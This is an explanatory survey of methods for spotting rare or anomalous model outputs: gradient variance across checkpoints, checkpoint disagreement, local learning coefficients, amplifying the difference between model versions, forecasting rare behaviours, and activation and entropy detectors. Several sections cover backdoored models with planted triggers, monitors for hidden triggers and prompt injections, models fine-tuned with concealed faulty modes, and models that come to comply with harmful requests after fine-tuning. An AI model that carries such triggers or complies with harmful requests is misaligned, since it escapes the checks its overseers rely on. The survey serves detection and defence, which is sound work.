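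### Gradients that change between checkpoints

A predicted label can stay the same while the pixels that determine it change. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, measure such changes. At each checkpoint t, they compute the gradient S_{t,i} of the predicted class's raw score (before the network turns it into a probability) with respect to each pixel i. GraNd and the Fisher scores, by contrast, use gradients with respect to the parameters. The variance of gradients (VoG) over K checkpoints and N pixels is

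$$\text{VoG}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(S_{t,i}-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

where μ_i is the mean gradient at pixel i. Despite its name, the score is an average of standard deviations. For a picture with two pixels and three checkpoints, suppose the gradients are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 at the first pixel and always 0.1 at the second. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0, so the VoG is 0.07. The final step compares this with other images of the same class. If "ship" images have a mean VoG of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, this picture is about two standard deviations above the mean.

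The calculation can use the true class for training images. For unlabelled images it uses the predicted class, and the ranking remains informative. Agarwal and colleagues show the 25 ImageNet test images with the highest scores and the 25 with the lowest for ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters). The classifier got 15 of the highest-scoring images wrong and 3 of the lowest-scoring ones, and two of those 3 errors confused near-synonyms such as "bathtub" and "tub". Its error rate over the whole test set was 23%, or about 6 in 25. Cluttered pictures, extreme close-ups and unusual angles tended to score high.

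The choice of checkpoints can reverse the ranking. Images with a high VoG had lower error rates than the rest when VoG was calculated over the first three epochs, but higher error rates when it was calculated over the last three. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that easy examples dominate the early updates and hard examples dominate the late ones. The last three checkpoints gave almost the same ranking as the full set, so a developer needs only a few checkpoints from the end of training.

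They also shuffled 20% of the training labels and found that the mean VoG of the affected examples differed from that of the rest (p < 0.001). This is weak evidence that VoG can detect mislabelled examples, because with 50,000 images even a tiny difference in means would be statistically significant.

The out-of-distribution test used a LeNet, a small early image classifier, trained on handwritten digits and tested on digits with 15 kinds of corruption. VoG had an average AUROC of 0.854, third among ten methods, behind two based on autoencoders (0.899 and 0.959). VoG needed no second model, and its results varied less between corruptions than those of most other methods. Because the corrupted images still show the same digits, the test covers damaged pixels but not new content.

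It is also unclear whether anomalies score high or low. For one of their other measures, Agarwal and colleagues reversed the sign of the scores before treating corrupted digits as the class to detect. This suggests that corrupted digits scored lower than clean ones, the opposite of what they found for misclassified photographs. If so, a developer who expected all anomalies to score high would miss the corrupted digits.

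### Sampling near the finished model

*Interpreting Complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also tracks an input's loss across many versions of a model, but it creates those versions after training. The method starts from the trained parameters θ*, changes them slightly many times and records the loss on each input after every change. It draws on singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings produce the same function.

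The theory measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A higher λ means a more fragile solution, because the volume shrinks faster. With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum loss form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If ε shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times narrower and the second only 10 times narrower.

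To explore the nearby settings, the method takes gradient steps on training data, adds random noise at each step and pulls the parameters back towards θ*. The per-sample coefficient for an input x is

$$\hat\lambda(x)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\ell(\theta;x)\right]-\ell(\theta^*;x)\right)$$

where n is the number of training examples, the expectation is over the sampled parameters, and β sets how far the sampling strays from θ*. Suppose the finished model has a loss of 0.01 on each of two digits, and during sampling the average losses are 0.04 and 0.91. The increases are 0.03 and 0.90, so the second digit's coefficient is 30 times as large. The prediction for that digit depends on parameters that small changes easily upset.

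Running an input through saved checkpoints shows, in order, how the model reached its final prediction. Sampling starts from the final parameters, θ*, so it needs no saved checkpoints, though it does need training data. If it works as intended, each sampled model is a random draw from the parameters around θ*, and the order of the draws carries no information. A reply under the post explains that the losses on two inputs are worth comparing only at the same sampled parameters, where they can show whether both inputs depend on the same parts of the model. Sampling therefore measures how fragile a prediction is, not when the model learned it.

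The main test used a network with about 200,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits with 10% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled digits had much higher coefficients than the others. A simple linear model trained on the full sequences of losses identified the mislabelled digits with over 95% accuracy and 96% precision. Precision is the more informative figure because, if a tenth of the test cases were mislabelled, a model that called every digit normal would already be 90% accurate.

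A smaller test described in the post fine-tuned a language model from the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The training data was simple children's stories with a few planted texts, each pairing a trigger phrase with a strange ending. In the printed results, the four planted texts have coefficients of 270 to 364 and the seven ordinary stories 170 to 217, so the coefficient separates them perfectly, while the loss before sampling has an AUROC of only 0.68. Two of the planted endings were strings of code characters, which the post acknowledges simpler methods would also catch. The strongest evidence for the method is a planted text with a plain English ending about smuggling a printed gun through an airport. Its loss was lower than that of most of the ordinary stories, but its coefficient was 270.

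*Interpreting Complexity* treats the planted texts as memorised, but the losses on them before sampling range from 4.9 to 10.1. If these are average losses per token, the model gave the tokens of the text with the highest loss a typical probability of about 1 in 25,000, so it had not memorised that text at all. The coefficients may then reflect how strange the texts are rather than whether the model memorised them.

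The post also applied an isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. It gave the planted texts higher anomaly scores, most clearly after about 100 sampling steps. The method needs no labels, so a developer could use it without knowing what the anomalies look like, but four examples are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

### Error, difficulty and novelty

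If all checkpoints agree on an unfamiliar input, its disagreement score is zero, the best possible. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier has no "lighthouse" class. If every checkpoint from the first epoch on labels a lighthouse by the sea as a ship, the score will not reveal the mistake.

One of Rabanser's own experiments shows why this can happen. He trained a linear classifier on two groups of points, centred at a and −a on the horizontal axis. When the groups overlapped, the boundary between them moved abruptly during training, and points in the ambiguous region had high scores. When a was 5, the groups were far apart, the boundary stayed nearly still, and scores were low across the plane, including regions with no training data. Every checkpoint would give the same label to a point far beyond either group, even though that point would be the strangest input.

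VoG has a similar weakness. In a test with two groups of points, Agarwal and colleagues found the highest scores near the decision boundary, so a strange point far from it would probably score low. For a linear classifier, the gradient of a class score with respect to the input is the list of weights for that class, which is the same for every input. VoG therefore could not distinguish any two inputs with the same predicted class.

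Rabanser found that house numbers and deliberately manipulated images scored differently from ordinary CIFAR test images. He calls this evidence preliminary and notes that such inputs vary much more than errors do. Many unfamiliar images probably fall near a boundary between classes and make the checkpoints disagree, but the score then reflects their ambiguity rather than their novelty. According to the 2022 work, the score can also fail on ordinary inputs, either because the predictions settle on a wrong label or because they never settle even though the final answer is right. Among the most stable tenth of predictions on photographs of car models, 1.5% were wrong.

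A high score is also ambiguous. Rabanser distinguishes uncertainty due to noisy or overlapping classes, which no model can remove, from uncertainty due to limited data or a limited model. Checkpoints can disagree for either reason, so a blurred photograph and a sharp one of a rare heron can both score high. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work in which selective classifiers rejected a disproportionate share of inputs from minority groups. A developer who used disagreement to flag anomalies would probably also flag many valid rare inputs.

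Fragility under sampling tracks complexity more closely than error. *Interpreting Complexity* also trained a small transformer on two kinds of arithmetic. The model answered most of the questions correctly, yet products involving two-digit numbers had much higher coefficients than single-digit ones, and multiplication by zero had the lowest. The method may be able to flag an output that a model has memorised, such as the response to a planted trigger, but there is no obvious reason it would flag a new output that the model composed from well-learned parts.

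### Checkpoints compared with an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately from different random starting points. Selective prediction with an ensemble usually means averaging the models' probabilities and rejecting inputs whose highest average is low. The table gives Rabanser's results for ResNet-18 as percentage accuracy on the 80% of test images that the classifier answered. Each ensemble had ten models.

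| Dataset | Final confidence | Self-Adaptive Training | Checkpoints | Ensemble | Ensemble with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 87.1 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 87.6 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 |

The ensemble did better on three datasets and the checkpoints on one, mostly by small margins. Rabanser matched all the methods' accuracy at full coverage, so the table compares only how well each method chooses which inputs to reject. This matching hides another advantage of ensembles, which usually make fewer errors before any inputs are rejected.

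Late checkpoints from one run usually lie in the same basin of the loss, a region of similar solutions, while separate runs can end in different basins. Separately trained models may therefore disagree about an unfamiliar input on which one run's checkpoints all agree. This is a reason to prefer an ensemble for detecting novelty, but Rabanser's table covers only errors on familiar kinds of image. If all ten models in an ensemble learn the same shortcut, they will also all classify the lighthouse as a ship.

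Ten checkpoints were enough if the classifier rejected at most 30 to 50% of inputs. When it rejected more, 25 to 50 checkpoints worked better. A ResNet-18 takes about 44 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 50 checkpoints take about 2.2 gigabytes. Ten checkpoints need the same storage and the same ten forward passes per input as a ten-member ensemble, but the ensemble needs ten training runs instead of one. VoG with three checkpoints takes about as much computation as six forward passes, because computing a gradient roughly doubles the work at each checkpoint. Sampling takes far more computation because it needs a forward pass per input at every step. For the small digit classifier, 1,000 steps on 3,000 inputs took about 30 seconds on a laptop. On a large language model, the same procedure would require 1,000 passes per output, plus the training steps that move the parameters.

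Checkpoints have a further advantage when a model is trained under differential privacy. Each additional training run on the same data weakens the privacy guarantee, so training an ensemble means either weaker privacy or more noise. The checkpoints of a single private run are already covered by that run's guarantee. Rabanser found that the checkpoint method gave the most competitive results under differential privacy, especially when the privacy requirement was strict.

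For a language model with 12 billion parameters, ten 16-bit checkpoints take 240 gigabytes and fifty take 1.2 terabytes. Storing them costs much less than nine more training runs, but running every output through ten checkpoints takes about ten times as much computation as scoring it once. A developer could check only a sample of outputs, or only those already flagged by a test that needs less computation. The choice of checkpoints also matters more than for an image classifier. Rabanser warns that if the training data change during the run, early checkpoints reflect a different task, and disagreement with them may be unrelated to uncertainty. Many language models switch to a different data mix near the end of training, so a late disagreement could be due to the switch alone.

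## Rare outputs of deployed language models

Disagreement between checkpoints is harder to interpret for a chatbot than for an image classifier, whose checkpoints disagree only about a photograph's label. A chatbot's answer has no correct label, and two checkpoints can word equally good answers in completely different ways. Outputs are also harder to judge than training examples, because the model usually assigns a fairly high probability to text it generated. The model may also have acquired the behaviour during fine-tuning, in which case no pretraining checkpoint would have shown it.

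### Why strange outputs have ordinary losses

If a program samples each token from the model's probabilities, the expected loss of the output equals the model's entropy. Outputs, including most bizarre ones, therefore almost always fall inside the model's typical set.

Suppose a model insults the user in one response out of a million. If insulting and ordinary responses vary equally in their wording, the total negative log-probability of an insulting response is about 13.8 nats (the natural logarithm of a million) higher than that of an ordinary one. Averaged over 500 tokens, this adds only 0.028 nats to the per-example loss. If the losses of single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the totals for ordinary responses have a standard deviation of about 22 nats, which hides the difference. A detector that used only the least probable token would do better if one word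 accounted for the whole difference, but the difference may be spread over several words.

Researchers who try to recognise machine-written text rely on this tendency of models to give their own outputs high probabilities. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, compared a text x with k slightly altered copies:

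$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x'_j)}$$

Here x'_j is the j-th altered copy. A high score means almost any change to the wording makes the text less probable. The test data combined 300 human texts with 300 machine-written continuations. Scores from OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, separated its own continuations from the human texts with an AUROC of 0.91, but ChatGPT's with only 0.58. A model with 125 million parameters reached 0.81 on ChatGPT's text.

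When Pythia checkpoints were used to detect machine-generated text, the final checkpoint was consistently the worst, and one from the middle of training usually did best. Earlier checkpoints can therefore carry information about a text that the finished model's loss does not. But this test separates machine text from human text, so it doesn't show whether checkpoints can separate a chatbot's rare outputs from its ordinary ones, since both are machine text.

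Fine-tuning adds to the difficulty. In a research post, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes giving OLMo 2 1B a request to say something harmful. The model refused all 50,000 times before a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but complied in about 1 in 100 attempts afterwards. Zero in 50,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 17,000, so the behaviour may already have existed at a much lower rate, but a developer testing the earlier checkpoint this way would have seen no sign of it.

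### One in a million

Rarity makes even a very accurate detector hard to use. Let π be the share of outputs that are anomalous, and let TPR and FPR be the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. The number of false alarms for each true one is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}}$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million outputs, and a detector for it has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a billion outputs, 1,000 are anomalous and the detector catches 990 of them. It also flags about a million normal outputs, which is roughly 1,000 false alarms for each anomalous output it catches.

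Published detectors mostly have higher false-positive rates than that. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses separate embedding models to turn texts into lists of numbers and flags those far from a collection of safe examples. When set to catch 95% of offensive texts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones on one benchmark and 3.5% on another, while the best competing method wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's internal activations for signs of hidden triggers. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it missed 0.9% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 15.2% of clean ones. The table shows what these rates would mean for behaviours of different frequencies.

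| Detector | TPR | FPR | False alarms per true one, at 1 in 100 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, first benchmark | 95% | 2.0% | 2 | 21,000 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, second benchmark | 95% | 3.5% | 4 | 37,000 |
| Min and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 15.2% | 15 | 153,000 |

Both methods target threats that may be far more common than one in a million, and the first is quite usable at a rate of 1 in 100. The 2.0% figure may not hold in practice, though, because the safe examples were instructions written for chatbots, while the offensive ones came from collections of social media posts. The detector may be responding partly to the type of text, so it might also flag harmless posts.

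If a second detector with the same error rates checked everything the hypothetical one flagged, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only about one false alarm would remain for each true alarm. But two detectors that use similar information will probably make some of the same mistakes, which would leave more false alarms.

### Exaggerating what fine-tuning changed

Instead of waiting for a rare output, a developer can try to make it common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to do this with two checkpoints, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. It is the nearest thing to a training-dynamics detector for rare outputs, although it generates new text rather than scoring existing text. At each position, both models compute their logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. The method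 then exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amp}}=\text{logits}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\left(\text{logits}_{\text{after}}-\text{logits}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

It draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds the token to the text and repeats. In terms of probabilities, this is the same as

$$p_{\text{amp}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

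If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.3%, setting α to 1 triples it again, to 0.9% before rescaling. The effect compounds over a sentence, so a behaviour that fine-tuning made slightly more likely at each of several tokens can become much more common.

Goodfire tried this in three settings:

| Model and behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
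| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its reinforcement learning: complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A Llama 3 8B model with a planted trigger: giving the triggered response without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first setting, a developer would need about 30,000 normal samples, but only about 90 amplified samples, for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer. Each amplified sample takes roughly twice the computation because both models have to run.

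The second setting comes closest to forecasting, because the amplified checkpoint revealed the behaviour after 5% of the run, when normal sampling still found nothing. With normal sampling, the model complied about once in 300 attempts after 30% of the run, and once in 100 by the end. The high α suits the early checkpoint, where the model has changed little, because it makes a token 6.7 times as likely if training has raised its probability by a tenth. Later in the run, when the models differ more, the same α could produce nonsense.

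The triggered model was an easier case than a careful attacker would present, because it sometimes gave its hidden response without the trigger. A second model that Goodfire tested did the same. If a model had learned to give the response only when triggered, there might be nothing to amplify.

The rates also depend on how harmfulness is judged. A language model judged the answers in the first setting, and the printed examples include a mild suggestion to build a friendship with a husband before leaving him. One of the printed OLMo answers ends by declining the request.

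Amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs, as the post acknowledges, and it could produce answers that the real model would almost never give. A developer who finds a worrying answer still has to estimate its true frequency. The method also misses any behaviour that is equally common in both checkpoints, such as an unwanted behaviour learned in pretraining that fine-tuning did not change.

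One could also score an existing output with the same two checkpoints, by comparing its log-probability before and after fine-tuning. This would be another likelihood ratio, with the fine-tuned model as the specific one. But most of what fine-tuning makes more likely is intended, such as a polite tone, so a high ratio alone would be weak evidence of a problem.

### Scoring outputs across checkpoints

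Nobody appears to have published a detector that scores a language model's own outputs by their losses across the model's checkpoints. The closest study is *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), which followed model-written texts through the checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

One study looked for texts to which small language models assign higher probability than large ones do. Corrupting human-written text produced none, because larger models gave lower perplexity even to strings of random tokens. False answers to multiple-choice questions also failed, because larger models gave those lower perplexity too. The study then generated texts by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's token probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's and sampling from the positive differences. The results were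 grammatical but odd, for instance "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great".

Early in training, these texts became more probable in every model. They stayed that way in the smallest model but later became less probable in the larger ones. The contrast between the two models used to write the texts partly results from how the texts were written, but the pattern also held for OPT models of other sizes. Fully trained models from another family ranked the texts in the same way.

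A late rise in loss might therefore mark text that a model has learned to avoid, but a finished model rarely writes such text. When Xia and colleagues generated text normally from the large model, the text's perplexity fell during training. The false answers also show that being wrong does not by itself make a text less probable as models grow.

A better design would compare each output with similar texts. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) does this for grammar. It scores 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences per category at checkpoints from step 100 to step 30,800 and looks for when a gap in perplexity opens between them. There is generally no gap at the start of training. Because the paired sentences are matched, general improvement in the model affects both and largely cancels out.

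The following test is only an illustration of how a developer could apply the same idea to outputs. The developer keeps ten checkpoints, some from late pretraining, some from fine-tuning and the finished model. For each output x, the developer collects a few hundred ordinary responses from the same model to similar prompts, matched for length, language and sampling settings. The basic measurement is how much the loss on x fell between checkpoint t and the finished model T, leaving out the loss on the prompt:

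$$g_t(x)=\ell(\theta_t;x)-\ell(\theta_T;x)$$

The score compares this drop with the mean m_t and standard deviation s_t of the drops for the matched responses:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\frac{g_t(x)-m_t}{s_t}\right)^2$$

Matched responses score about 1 on average. Here is an invented output with three earlier checkpoints instead of nine:

| | Late pretraining | Start of fine-tuning | Middle of fine-tuning |
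|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop for matched responses | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Drop for the output | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The score is (0.25 + 4 + 16)/3, or about 6.8. The output became probable unusually late, which suggests that something in the second half of fine-tuning produced it.

To set a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the developer could score 10,000 other ordinary responses and take the tenth-highest score. With only ten responses at or above the threshold, the true rate could easily differ from 0.1% by a third. For a rate of one in a million, the developer would need about ten million responses to get the same relative precision.

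The computation required would limit how many outputs the developer could check. Scoring a prompt and response of 1,000 tokens in total with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 × 10¹³ operations per checkpoint, or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for ten checkpoints. Scoring a billion responses with all ten would take about eleven times as much computation as training the model on 300 billion tokens. Scoring one in a hundred of those responses would take about 11% as much computation as training.

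The test would probably flag many harmless outputs, because developers fine-tune models to teach them new skills, and good answers that depend on those skills also become probable late in training. It would miss harmful text that the model learned early, such as an ordinary phishing email. It might also miss a strange answer made entirely of familiar phrases.

A small experiment could test this idea. Goodfire's fine-tuned Llama model gives harmful answers to one question about once in 10,000 attempts, so a million samples would yield about 100 harmful answers. Researchers could then measure whether S separates those answers from the harmless ones better than the finished model's loss does, and whether using ten checkpoints works better than using only the two from before and after fine-tuning.

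### Forecasting rare behaviours

Other methods need only the finished model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a behaviour is to appear among many more queries than a developer can test. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. This probability may be 1 in 100,000 even for a query that the model has refused every time.

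Small probabilities add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. But a few queries often carry most of the risk, so the forecast concentrates on the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest score among n queries should grow roughly linearly with log n for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

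Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, −log p falls to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast probability for the riskiest query is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

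The main experiments tested Claude models, whose sizes Anthropic has not published, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk across 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

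Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in each answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones would require extrapolating much further. They also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker could deliberately send ones that don't. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from real queries during deployment, which would reduce this problem. But the method only forecasts how often a bad behaviour will occur once the developer has named it, so it can't predict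 strange outputs of a kind that nobody has considered.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some behaviours may have an elicitation probability too low to measure by sampling, even on the riskiest test queries. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose target tokens that were the model's top prediction on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. To find the true rates, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs through each model. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 model runs.

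One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the behaviour is more common and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{behaviour}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{behaviour}]\right]$$

Here p is the original distribution of inputs and q is the new one. Suppose the model produces the target only after a code word that appears in one in a million inputs under p. If the word appears in half of the inputs under q, each success has a weight of 2 in a million. About 500 successes in 1,000 samples then give the correct estimate of one in a million.

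The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a behaviour without finding an input that triggers it. Its best version records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. With 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

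Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Activation extrapolation could still be useful where triggers are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Searching for an input that produces a particular code is impractical, but treating the codes as random gives the right probability without a search.

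These models are very small, and the setting was artificial. Every input consisted of independently chosen tokens, and every behaviour was a single token that the developer could simply have blocked. Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Unusual activations in "quirky" models

Activation-based detectors come closer to flagging unforeseen behaviour, because the developer needs only examples of normal operation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from the other, such as Bob.

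The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out Bob-like cases among harder questions with names they had not seen. A basic detector measures how far the activations h are from the normal average μ:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how normal activations vary together. Like the Fisher matrix in the gradient scores, it gives more weight to shifts in directions where activations usually vary little.

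The table gives AUROCs for five tasks on which both models had learned the faulty behaviour. "Mean" is the average over many detectors, and "best" is the highest AUROC for any of them.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
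| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and often close to chance elsewhere. A developer could not rely on reaching the scores in the "best" columns, because choosing the best detector requires labelled anomalies. The strongest single method, which also used unlabelled test data, averaged 0.936 across tasks for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Among methods that did not use the test data, the best averages were 0.852 and 0.762.

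Even an AUROC of 0.936 may be far too low for detecting a rare behaviour. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed Gaussian distributions of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 17% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 0.5% at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

It is also unclear how much these detectors respond to faulty answers. The strongest method scored 0.926 on Mistral even for questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer, so it seems to detect the model's operating mode. This could help a developer find hidden modes, but many flagged outputs may be correct. The original test used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding more names made detection harder on almost every task, which suggests that earlier detectors were partly responding to the names.

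Combining detectors may not help much. Detectors that used activations in different ways tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, and the correlations between their AUROCs were 0.97 and 0.99. Adding a second activation-based detector is therefore unlikely to remove false alarms as efficiently as adding an independent one would.

Min and colleagues apply the same distance to the change in activations from each layer to the next, just before the model generates its first token. Their monitor needs 200 clean examples and adds less than 0.1% to the running time. It flagged all text-based prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process, on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. But 200 examples can't reliably set a false-positive rate much below 1%. The researchers aimed for 10% and got 12 to 16% in the tests with hidden triggers.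 The monitor also checks only the model's state after it has processed the prompt, so it would miss a rare output that depends on an unlucky token choice halfway through an answer.

### Token probabilities and hallucinations

Hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact, are much more common than one output in a million, so researchers can collect enough of them to train and test detectors. Many of these detectors use the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

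$$H_i=-\sum_{v}p_\theta(v\mid x_{<i})\log p_\theta(v\mid x_{<i})$$

where v runs over the vocabulary and x_{<i} is the text so far. Entropy measures how undecided the model was before it chose a token, so it can be high even when the chosen token was the most probable one. If a model gives one year a probability of 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each, choosing the top year still leaves a sign of uncertainty.

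Averaging entropy over a whole answer can hide one uncertain name or date. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the mean entropy with the maximum and compares both with a reference distribution. Across ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, this score did better than other single-pass methods that need no access to the model's internals. The paper also bounds the score's calibration error and proves that the chance of detecting a hallucination approaches 1 as answers get longer. The detection result can apply only to hallucinations whose entropies differ from those of correct answers, and a model that has learned a popular myth may state it with low entropy throughout.

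*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) detects hallucinations from the ordered sequence of token uncertainties within a single answer, rather than from changes during training. It records the log-probabilities of 20 tokens at each position and trains a network of about 5 million parameters to recognise patterns in the sequence. On a benchmark covering ten kinds of task, the version for Llama 3.1 8B reached a macro-F1 score of 67.0, compared with 34.0 for perplexity alone and 64.0 for a text-reading detector with about 30 times as many parameters. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful answers, so a detector can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

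Some results were much weaker. For code, *HALT* scored 47.7, while a simple entropy measure scored 66.7. Most of the benchmark's answers came from other models, so the network worked from the probabilities Llama assigned to text it had not written. On Llama's own answers, the AUROC was 0.90 for one question-answering dataset, 0.65 for another and 0.59 for news summaries.

A detector trained on one model also transferred poorly to another. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version to Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall score fell from 67.0 to 54.0. Random guesses in the right proportions would be expected to score 50.7. Training used about 60,000 labelled answers, and between about 30% and 95% of the answers in each category of the benchmark were hallucinated. If a behaviour occurs once in a million outputs, collecting even 1,000 natural examples would require searching about a billion outputs.
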